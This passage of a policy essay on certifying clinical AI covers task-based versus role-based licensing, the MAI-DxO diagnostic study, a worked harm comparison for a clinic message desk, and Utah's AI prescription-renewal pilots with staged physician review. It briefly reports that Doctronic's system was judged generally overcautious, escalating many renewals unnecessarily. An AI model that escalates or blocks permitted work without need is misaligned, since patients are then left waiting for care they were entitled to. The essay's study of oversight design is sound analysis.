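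LawFairy, which the SRA also authorised in 2025, gives generative AI a much smaller role. Fixed rules decide which of more than 70 UK immigration and nationality routes fits an applicant, and generative AI only supports the interface (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). Solicitors at other firms handle the questions that need judgement. This makes the certified part easy to inspect, but somebody has to write the rules in advance. That is easier for visa categories, which already have published rules, than for interpreting a patient's description of chest pain.

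### Conditions for automated driving

Automated driving has a well-developed version of the certificate's conditions, called the operational design domain. It is the set of conditions in which a driving system should be able to work, including the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. The term comes from a standard of SAE International, an engineering society. In September 2021, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Cruise to run driverless cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, in nothing worse than light rain and light fog.

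The department let the system do all of the driving but limited where and when it could drive, rather than approving left turns, lane changes and parking one by one. A clinic could do the same by letting the AI run the message desk only during office hours, when a nurse is down the corridor. Such conditions are attractive because a clock or a map can enforce most of them without relying on the AI system's judgement.

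A driverless car that reaches the edge of its domain must also bring itself to a safe stop. An AI system that handles a clinic's messages can seldom stop safely, because a patient with chest pain who gets no reply may assume that nothing is wrong. The clinic's certificate therefore needs its last line, which covers what happens to all other cases.

An operating domain can exclude only the difficulties that someone anticipated. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. Its permits allowed it to drive on that street at that hour. California suspended the permits later that month.

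### Too many tasks to certify

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) point out in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. They argue that this approach is hard to apply to generative models because one model can work across many fields of medicine, and they would prefer to license clinical AI somewhat as states license clinicians.

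Certifying task by task is difficult partly because tasks have no natural size. Prescription refills can be divided into blood pressure tablets and antidepressants, antidepressants into first and later renewals, and so on until each patient is a separate task. The FDA's unit, the function, has no fixed size either. The agency's draft guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, defines a function as a "distinct purpose of the product", and that purpose can be the whole intended use or only part of it.

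The number of test cases also grows quickly as findings are added. Aidoc is developing software that would draft preliminary reports on chest X-rays covering more than 100 findings. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that the FDA has given the software breakthrough status, which brings closer contact with the agency during review but is not a clearance. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced that a rival's report-drafting software gained the same status in November. At 280 cases for each finding, 100 findings would take 28,000 cases. One scan can serve as a case for several findings, and Aidoc's January study drew its 3,080 cases from 1,769 scans. Even at that rate, the company would need about 16,000 images, including about 140 examples of each rare disease on the list.

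Harrison.ai had already asked the FDA in October 2025 to let companies with an existing clearance add new capabilities without submitting each for review, provided they studied them after release, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argued that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and it blamed regulation. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would also admit entirely new products with new designs and data sources. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

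Harrison.ai sells this software, and hospitals have other reasons to hold back, such as doubts about who will pay. The agency also cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, so review has not stopped. But the company has a point about pace, because a developer can add dozens of abilities to a general model in one update, and no agency will review them one at a time before the next update.

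The clinic's position is much easier than the FDA's because the clinic needs certificates only for the tasks it will assign, and there are three at the message desk. It doesn't need to know whether the model can do anything else, such as translate Latin or draft a divorce petition, and it can forbid all other tasks without listing them.

The clinic can also stop dividing tasks fairly early. A split is worth making only if it would change what the clinic permits and someone can tell the cases apart when they arrive. Separating blood thinners from other refills meets both conditions, because a mistake with them can be fatal and the drug's name is in the record. Separating patients who play down their symptoms from those who don't would be more valuable, but nobody can tell them apart before reading their messages, and perhaps not afterwards. The number of available test cases also limits how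 finely the clinic can divide tasks.

If fifty clinics each tested the same model for handling refills, they would repeat a lot of work. They could instead share the tests that depend only on the model and run their own tests on whatever differs locally, such as the patients, the record system and the instructions to the model.

Per-task certification works much less well where users choose the tasks. A hospital that gives its doctors a general assistant doesn't assign it specific tasks, and a doctor may ask it to check a dose and then to draft a letter to an insurer. The hospital can limit the assistant to a menu of certified functions, but the doctors then lose much of what they wanted it for. It can instead certify "answering doctors' questions" as a single task, but that certificate would cover most of medicine.

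## The case for certifying the whole role

Doctors choose which tasks to give a general AI assistant, so a list of certified tasks may be a poor guide to what the system ends up doing. Supporters of whole-role certification would instead ask whether patients fare better with the system in the job than with whoever does the job now.

### Work that nobody lists

Testing how well a system books appointments doesn't show whether it will notice that a caller is short of breath. A trial of the whole desk could. The clinic could pick half its patients at random, let the system answer them for a year while staff answer the rest, and count emergency admissions, complaints and repeat messages in both halves. If the system books perfectly but ignores breathless callers, its half should have more emergency admissions, even if nobody thought to test for breathlessness. A small clinic might wait years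 for enough such cases to see the difference, but the trial would at least measure what happens to patients.

Most medical tests of AI measure something narrower than the whole role. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) points out that, with few exceptions, researchers have tested language models on single static tasks, such as naming a diagnosis from a written case. Clinicians also have to decide what to find out next.

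*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated case in which that decision was the hard part. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which runs the same model as a panel of imaginary doctors, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, then confirmed the answer with a blood test, for $795 in all. The patient didn't need a brain scan, so a certificate for reading brain scans would not have helped.

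A certificate for "deciding what to ask next" would be nearly as broad as one for "answering doctors' questions".

If overall results are what count, human supervision should be judged by them too. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, disputes the usual view that the best care will come from doctors who use AI. Its authors include a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. They argue that AI alone could diagnose and treat patients better than doctors with AI, and that keeping a person involved may make the results worse. Many practising physicians sharply disagree. A hospital could settle the question for its own patients by comparing doctors alone, doctors with the system and the system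 alone, provided it was willing to test the system without doctors.

### Licensing an AI practitioner

Bressman and colleagues published the best-known proposal for whole-role certification in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. They begin with the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe without a human signature. They think independent practice may still be a stretch, but they would license clinical AI much as states license clinicians. This table gives the AI side of their comparison of the two licensing systems, as reproduced by Penn LDI, and adds what each step applies to.

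| Step | What would happen | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | The system sits national "board examinations" for AI | Each predefined competence |
| Residency | It works under supervision at accredited health systems | The system at work |
| Licence | The licensing body sets permitted functions, patients and autonomy | Each function |
| Local privileges | A hospital's AI committee decides what to allow on site | Each function |
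| Annual retest | The system repeats updated benchmarks, and the board reviews clinical results | Each competence, and the system at work |
| Discipline | A board investigates complaints and publishes its actions | The system |

The proposal licenses the system as a practitioner, but half of the table is about individual functions, so the design is mixed. A hospital could withdraw the system's privilege to interpret images and leave the others in place, much as it can stop a surgeon from doing one operation. The proposal differs from per-task certification mainly in the residency, where supervisors see the system handle whatever work comes up, and in the disciplinary board, which would consider the system's whole record.

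Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal digital licensing board. The FDA could keep its role before a product reaches the market, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle complaints.

It is unclear what the licence should cover. According to Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, developers would get a licence for the base model. But Penn LDI notes that one company may build that model, a second may adapt it, and others may add plug-ins. A hospital using the finished product would then be relying on a licence for the model as it was before those changes. Annual retesting has a similar weakness if the vendor changes the model every few months.

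Under the proposal, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable for restricted or high-risk functions, while developers are liable for low-risk work that the system does with some autonomy. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* predicts that this clarity will make a market in AI insurance possible. This division may also give developers a reason to keep a nominal supervisor in place, since the supervisor would then be liable.

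Three editors at the JAMA journals replied in the same issue with *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025). They call the idea a "clever thought experiment" and welcome its flexibility. They think existing rules can handle most single-purpose tools, but accept that a general model may err as a person does, through missing knowledge or a lapse of judgement. They leave three matters open. Somebody must still assess a model's potential for harm before anyone uses it, so some central regulation will probably remain. Nobody has settled who pays when the system is wrong. Medical boards know how to judge doctors but may not be able to acquire the expertise to judge AI.

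A residency can expose weaknesses that an exam missed, but it does so while the system is treating patients, so supervisors have to catch each error in time. For uneven systems, this is the most important concern. Comparing a model's errors to human lapses is also of limited use, because every copy of a model has the same flaws.

Other proposals go further towards licensing a role. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislators, would make autonomous clinical AI "an independent, new class of healthcare provider" and treat it as a professional service instead of a device. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) also offers licences by role, informational or autonomous, but combines them with risk tiers for different medical conditions. It says regulations must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. Concern about such protection is fair,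 because politics has done much to shape the limits on nurse practitioners, but a hospital still needs to know which conditions the system handles badly.

### A federal certificate for a rural clinic

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a more detailed version in JAMA in April 2026. It concerns autonomous clinical AI, which IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) describes as agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman explained how it would work for a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians.

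The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing without a clinician. The licence would last a year or two.

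In another mixed design, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, to certify competence. States would have to accept its certificates, but they would control supervision, enforcement and scope of practice, the list of what the system may do. The same certified system could have more freedom in Arizona than in Texas, as a nurse practitioner does now.

The exam is probably the easiest requirement to meet. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, tells Lapid (2026) in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that AI can already get "a 100% pass rate" on multiple-choice medical questions. But he adds, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Most of the evidence about whether the system is safe therefore has to come from the supervised period. Bergman also treats validation on local patients as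 nonnegotiable, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning that a vendor's good results may not hold at another hospital.

Bergman's main argument is that only a system that does some of the work without clinicians adds capacity. Tools that help clinicians work faster can only stretch the supply a region already has, and seeing more patients faster may burn those clinicians out. For someone who now waits weeks for an appointment or drives hours to one, a system slightly worse than a good doctor could still be a large improvement.

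The safeguards are also hardest to supply at the rural clinic. The system is supposed to hand serious cases to a human, and somebody has to sign the prescriptions, but the clinic has lost its physicians. It would need a remote clinician with enough time for both tasks. If it could not find one, the limits on the licence would leave some patients waiting as long as before.

Outside these two groups, Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard also want oversight that resembles the training and certification of clinicians, because they think the rules for devices are badly suited to generative AI (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*).

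### MAI-DxO and the generalists

There is less evidence about whole roles than about tasks. The study that comes closest so far is one Microsoft's researchers published in *Science* in October 2026, in which their system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases one step at a time.

Nori and colleagues explain the method in the 2025 version. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the doctor or AI system orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because the researchers found that answering "not available" revealed which lines of inquiry were wrong. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's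 replies and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

A second model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or above counts as correct, which roughly means that the patient's treatment would not change much. MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to expensive tests.

The *Science* study used 304 famously difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper configuration got 81% of the difficult cases right.

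These differences are very large, and they concern the judgement that connects tasks as well as the tasks themselves, because the system had to choose its own questions and decide when it had enough information. Its lead was smaller on the ordinary cases, at 33 percentage points instead of 47. The physicians did better on these more typical cases, as expected, while the system did slightly worse. The two sets of cases come from different kinds of record, so this may reflect the records more than the system. Clinics still have reason to test ordinary cases and not assume that a system that solves hard cases will do well on them.

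The choice of human comparison also matters. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised the earlier version for comparing the system with only 21 generalists, who could not consult textbooks or colleagues. The open-book results address part of this criticism, since references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but left it far below the system's. However, the physicians still had no access to specialists, and a generalist would normally refer many of these patients. Nori and colleagues ask whether the proper comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. For a teaching hospital it is surely the team, but for a rural clinic it may be one doctor or none.

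None of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. Most people who message a clinic are not seriously ill, and a system that is good at diagnosing rare diseases might send many of them for scans they don't need. The Gatekeeper also answers in clear clinical language, which few patients do. In the 2025 version, the physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case, had no real patient to worry about, and could not return to the case the next day.

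EconoTimes adds that the simulation measured neither the quality of treatment nor what happened to patients, both of which are part of a role in medicine. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. Lapid reports that the study will test how well the system sorts patients in the emergency waiting room, which is close to what the clinic needs to know about its urgent messages.

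Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of actual emergency patients, among other tests, and it matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In one case it correctly suspected that lupus explained a patient's heart inflammation. But the model was reading records of patients whom other people had already treated, so this too shows good diagnosis rather than better health.

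### Comparing the system with the staff

Suppose the clinic accepts the comparative standard and measures its own staff on the same 10,000 messages a year. The staff figures below are invented, like the system's.

| Kind of message | Cases a year | Staff errors | System errors | Harm of one error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Administrative questions | 5,000 | 150 | 25 | 1 |
| Refill requests | 3,000 | 120 | 30 | 5 |
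| Explanations of laboratory results | 1,500 | 105 | 45 | 10 |
| Urgent symptom reports | 500 | 25 | 100 | *w* |
| All messages | 10,000 | 400 | 200 | |

The system makes half as many errors as the staff and is better at three kinds of message out of four. On urgent reports it makes four times as many errors. The last column says how much harm an average error does, with a wrong answer to an administrative question counting as 1. The clinic multiplies errors by harm in each row and adds up the results:

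Staff: 150 × 1 + 120 × 5 + 105 × 10 + 25*w* = 1,800 + 25*w*

System: 25 × 1 + 30 × 5 + 45 × 10 + 100*w* = 625 + 100*w*

For the same system and the same staff, which does less harm depends on *w*, the number of times worse a mishandled urgent report is than a wrong opening time. The two totals are equal when *w* is about 15.7. If *w* is 10, the system does less harm, with a total of 1,625 against 2,050 for the staff. If *w* is 50, the staff do less harm, with a total of 3,050 against 5,625 for the system.

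A weight of fifty seems more reasonable than ten when the error may be a missed heart attack, though many mishandled urgent reports will only delay an appointment. The clinic should choose the weights before it sees the results, because a vendor who chooses them afterwards can probably find a set that favours the product. The clinic should also check whether other reasonable weights would change the decision.

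A different human baseline can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the clinic has no nurse at weekends and urgent reports wait until Monday, so the staff mishandle 200 of them instead of 25. The system then does better on every row, so it comes out safer under any set of positive weights. The case for approving a flawed system is strongest in this situation.

If a competent nurse is available, leaving the urgent reports to her is better than both options. The total falls to 625 + 25*w*, which is lower than the other two totals for any positive *w*. A clinic that can divide the work this way doesn't have to accept the system's bad performance on urgent reports to get its good performance on the rest.

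Dividing the work fails if the system can't tell which reports are urgent. Suppose all 100 of its errors on urgent reports come from mistaking them for something else, and it handles the other 400 correctly. A rule that sends urgent reports to the nurse would send her only those 400. If she gets 5% of them wrong, she adds 20 errors, and the system still mishandles the 100 it didn't recognise, so the total rises from 100 to 120. The clinic must then either have a person read every message first, which gives up much of the saving, or choose between the system and the staff for the whole desk. The weighted comparison is the right way to make that choice.

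### Patients who lose by the change

Even when the weighted total favours the system, some patients may have grounds to object. In a total, enough correct refills can make up for a missed heart attack, but those refills do nothing for the patient who had the heart attack. This is an old objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best total of good over harm.

It is weaker if the same people gain and lose from the trade. If the clinic has 5,000 patients, the average patient sends 20 messages in ten years: ten administrative questions, six refill requests, three questions about laboratory results and one urgent report. These are the proportions in the table, so the break-even weight is again 15.7. If *w* is 10, that patient could reasonably prefer the system out of self-interest alone, accepting a higher risk on the urgent report in exchange for better answers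 to the other nineteen messages.

A patient with heart disease might send eight administrative questions, five refill requests, three questions about laboratory results and four urgent reports. For this patient, the break-even weight drops to about 3.6. With *w* at 10, the system would do considerably more expected harm to this patient than the staff would, even though it does less harm across the clinic. The improved average is a weak justification for that added harm.

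Rejecting the system would also leave some patients worse off. The staff give 60 more wrong explanations of laboratory results a year than the system would, and the patients who receive them could complain that the clinic had turned down something better for them. A rule that no patient may be made worse off would block nearly every change, including replacing one nurse with another. A more defensible rule is that many small gains cannot justify a serious added risk to a group that the clinic could have identified and protected.

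The clinic can identify its heart patients from their records before they write, so it can send all their messages to the nurse and let the system answer everyone else. This takes some of the nurse's time but does not depend on the system recognising an emergency. The clinic can't do the same for patients who play down their symptoms.

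## The case for widening the scope in stages: Utah's prescription permits

The clinic has no record of which patients play down their symptoms, so it can't send their messages to the nurse in advance. It could instead ask her to approve every reply at first. She would catch some of the system's mistakes, and after a few hundred messages the clinic would know much more about where the system makes them. It could then let the system send the kinds of reply that had proved reliable without her approval, while she kept checking the others.

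Under staged entrustment, what the system may do next depends on how it performs in reviewed work of this sort. A clinic can test a system only on the cases it thinks of, and a failure pocket may lie among the cases it doesn't. Real messages from the clinic's own patients include those cases, in their true proportions. While a nurse checks every reply, a mistake she notices only takes up some of her time. The clinic can therefore launch the system before settling whether it is reliable, as long as it chooses work it can check in full and decides what results would justify checking less.

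Utah's first permit for AI prescribing fixed the range of work at the start. Only the review was to be relaxed over time, much as a medical trainee progresses to less supervision on a single activity.

### What Doctronic may do

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement with a company that temporarily waives particular state rules, if the agency that enforces those rules also signs. Its first such agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. State and federal law do not otherwise let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it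 doesn't plan to intervene.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Doctronic's system may renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. A request goes through these steps:

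1. The patient opens an account, and an outside service checks the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system searches Surescripts, whose records show which prescriptions pharmacies have filled, for anything more recent.
4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it still works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
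5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician.

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, from vitamin E and melatonin to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. None is a controlled substance. The invented certificate for the clinic's refill desk barred both photographs and blood thinners. Utah accepted both, though the search of pharmacy records gives some protection against a photograph of an out-of-date bottle.

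The system automatically escalates a renewal if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, conflicting information, or signs that the drug may be causing complications, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The agreement does not state those thresholds. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. But if the system can't read the label or match the name, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support, although a patient who is almost out of medication would probably prefer a physician.

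Before launch, the best evidence for Doctronic's system came from a different task. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, whose authors include the company's chief executive. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Those are good results, but diagnosing a new patient is different from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure tablet for another 90 days, and when a system's competence is uneven, its performance on one task is weak evidence about the other. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that credited Utah with meaningful guardrails but criticised the limited evidence before deployment. A supporter of staged entrustment would reply that the review period exists to supply that evidence,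 but it can do so only if the review is thorough enough.

### From 250 patients to 250 in each group

Under the signed agreement, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases are analyzed every quarter.

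Some press reports give the initial requirement as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions of its own. The office must still approve each move.

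If 250 patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, there would be about 1.3 per drug. Requests are never spread evenly, so physicians might have seen dozens of renewals for common blood pressure tablets and none for many other drugs before the system began sending prescriptions by itself. The formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups the office means, the new rule requires 9 × 250 = 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, or about 12 per drug.

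Pooling requests across drugs can also hide a class of drugs that the system handles badly. Suppose four of the first 250 requests concerned blood thinners, and the system got those four wrong and the rest right. Its overall accuracy would still be 98.4%. When blood thinners have to reach 250 requests on their own, the same failure would be obvious.

But the classes differ widely in size. The class for blood thinners and related drugs has five entries, so its 250 prescriptions would average 50 per drug. The class for inflammation and pain has 50 entries, so it would average only five per drug, and it groups ibuprofen with prednisone, asthma inhalers and the lupus drug hydroxychloroquine. The state can't learn much about how the system handles prednisone from good results on ibuprofen. Grouping drugs by what can go wrong with a renewal would be more useful than grouping them by what they treat.

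Under the original rule, the system could have finished its first stage without a physician reviewing a single renewal of flecainide, a drug that treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists had vetted the formulary before launch and removed some drugs, but flecainide stayed on. The state removed it, along with a headache medicine containing butalbital, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised several drugs on the list. Experts found the problem by reading the list, and reviewing renewals for common drugs would not have revealed it, however many were reviewed.

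The later sampling gives little protection against a rare flaw. If the system makes the same bad renewal ten times and physicians review a random 5% of its work, their chance of seeing at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to about 65%, but in either case they would still have to recognise the mistake.

The schedule has a further gap because the agreement doesn't specify a version of the system. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update its clinical guidelines regularly and feed clinical outcomes back into training. Physicians could therefore review one version while patients receive renewals from another. The office would need to know which changes were large enough to restart the count.

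### What counts as passing

Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks for each stage but sets no numerical threshold for any of them. In the first stage, they are the share of requests the system approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Later stages add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, then satisfaction and speed. The office can refuse to let the pilot advance and can end it at any time for any reason, but no set number of bad renewals would automatically keep the system from advancing.

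The agreement with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric drugs, has numbers. In its comparison of the two pilots, the Utah Department of Commerce gives Legion's requirements as more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, all reviewed before issue, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, reviewed afterwards. Legion may therefore have at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Even a perfect run of 250 can't rule out an error rate of 1%, but the company and the public both know in advance what would count as failure.

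This would be demanding for the clinic's refill system, which makes 30 errors in 3,000 requests a year. In one month the system would handle 250 requests with two or three errors, so it would probably pass. Over the next four months it would make about ten errors in 1,000 requests and would have a roughly even chance of failing. These estimates assume the reviewing pharmacist is always right. In practice, some disagreements with the system would be the pharmacist's mistakes or matters on which two pharmacists would differ.

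Legion's scope is also narrower. Its system renews maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must stop and call a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for one. These conditions are much more specific than Doctronic's unstated thresholds, and a tester could check each of them with simulated patients. Mania may still be hard to detect, because the system has to recognize it from what the patient writes, and people in a manic episode often feel unusually well.

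### The first five months

Doctronic's system reportedly recommended renewal for 72% of requests in the pilot's first five months. The first physician reviewer agreed with it in 91% of cases, and agreement rose to 97% after a second review. Reviewers judged 69% of its escalations appropriate. Neither agreement rate would have met Legion's 98% requirement, had it applied to Doctronic.

These figures could imply very different levels of safety, depending on which requests the 91% covers. Out of 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewal for 720 and presumably escalated the other 280. If 31% of those escalations were unnecessary, a physician would have renewed the drug in about 87 of them. If the 91% covers all 1,000 requests, physicians disagreed with the system on 90, so nearly all the disagreements were unnecessary escalations and only a handful were renewals that a physician opposed.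 If it covers only the 720 recommended renewals, physicians opposed about 65 of them.

The state's account supports the safer reading. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, describes the system as generally overcautious and most of the disagreements as mild in risk. It also reports that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. If so, part of the 9% is ordinary disagreement between doctors, and a second physician might also fail a 98% requirement.

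The rise to 97% is harder to trust. If the second reviewer saw only disputed cases, the agreement rate could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the cases where the first physician had agreed with the system. In that case, the second reviewer would have sided with the system in about two-thirds of the disputes. To find out how often the first physician agreed with a bad renewal, Doctronic would also have to send the second reviewer a random sample of the agreed cases, without identifying them.

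Doctronic also appears to have supplied the reviewers. The agreement requires physicians with a Utah licence, and its reporting terms refer to the company's "in-house licensed physicians". Even if they were scrupulous, they worked for the company that wanted the review to end. The sample was also small. On 250 cases, the original size of the first stage, 91% agreement would mean only 22 or 23 disagreements, too few to show which drugs or patients led to them.

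About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incidents. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought they posed little danger to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had postponed most measurements of benefit until later stages.

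The absence of reported serious incidents is reassuring, but it is limited evidence about the system alone, because a physician was still approving every renewal at that point. Some harm may also have gone unreported. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who falls ill on a renewed drug may well go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of the company.

### Does a renewal need a fresh assessment?

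On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board believes a renewal requires a full clinical reassessment. For a patient who feels well, a renewal request that may look administrative can be the only time all year that a doctor asks whether the drug is still needed, safe and at the right dose. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, has also objected by letter.

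The state replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that the system makes its own assessment, including of side effects, interactions and allergies, and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. The state invited the board to examine the data and help vet future proposals, but noted that the board's role is advisory and objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

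Physician review is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it doesn't justify the later stages, in which the system sends renewals without waiting for a physician. The board feared those later stages. Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, expects similar disputes between agencies in other states that run such programmes, including Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gave a fuller answer in a May policy memorandum, which considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows only what pharmacies have dispensed, while a health record may contain kidney function, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy or a note that a specialist stopped the drug last month.

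The office compared the system with ordinary practice rather than with ideal care. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent results. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A strict rule about records could exclude many of the people who most need another way to get their medicines, and they may then get no renewal at all.

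Whole-role certification calls for this comparison with the existing staff, and it is fair. The memorandum also acknowledges the comparison's weakness. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Old records matter most in long-term illness, which is Doctronic's whole field.

Two of the office's other arguments are less persuasive. It cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals can help people who ran out and couldn't reach a doctor, but not those who forgot or who stopped because of cost or side effects. The office also argues that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. But the formulary includes metformin, which the memorandum itself uses as an example of a drug that requires kidney results, and levothyroxine, whose dose depends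 on thyroid tests.

The memorandum recommends a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and would note the reason if they declined. The office would add stricter conditions for some drugs. Before each refill, a patient on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding, recent declines in neurological function and planned procedures, and any positive answer would go to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, a physician would see the patient at about day 90, and the system would need current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

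With those conditions, the state moved much closer to the board's position on a few drugs but rejected it for the rest. This seems right in principle, because the value of a reassessment depends on the drug. That value also affects how we should interpret the agreement rates. If the reviewing physician sees only the information the system collected, and that information doesn't show that the patient's kidneys have begun to fail, the physician's decision will match the system's, the case will count as a success, and the patient will get the wrong dose.

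### Who answers for a bad renewal

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford who is on the state's list of advisers on healthcare AI, has raised concerns about accountability in the pilot. The documents provide solid support for her concerns.

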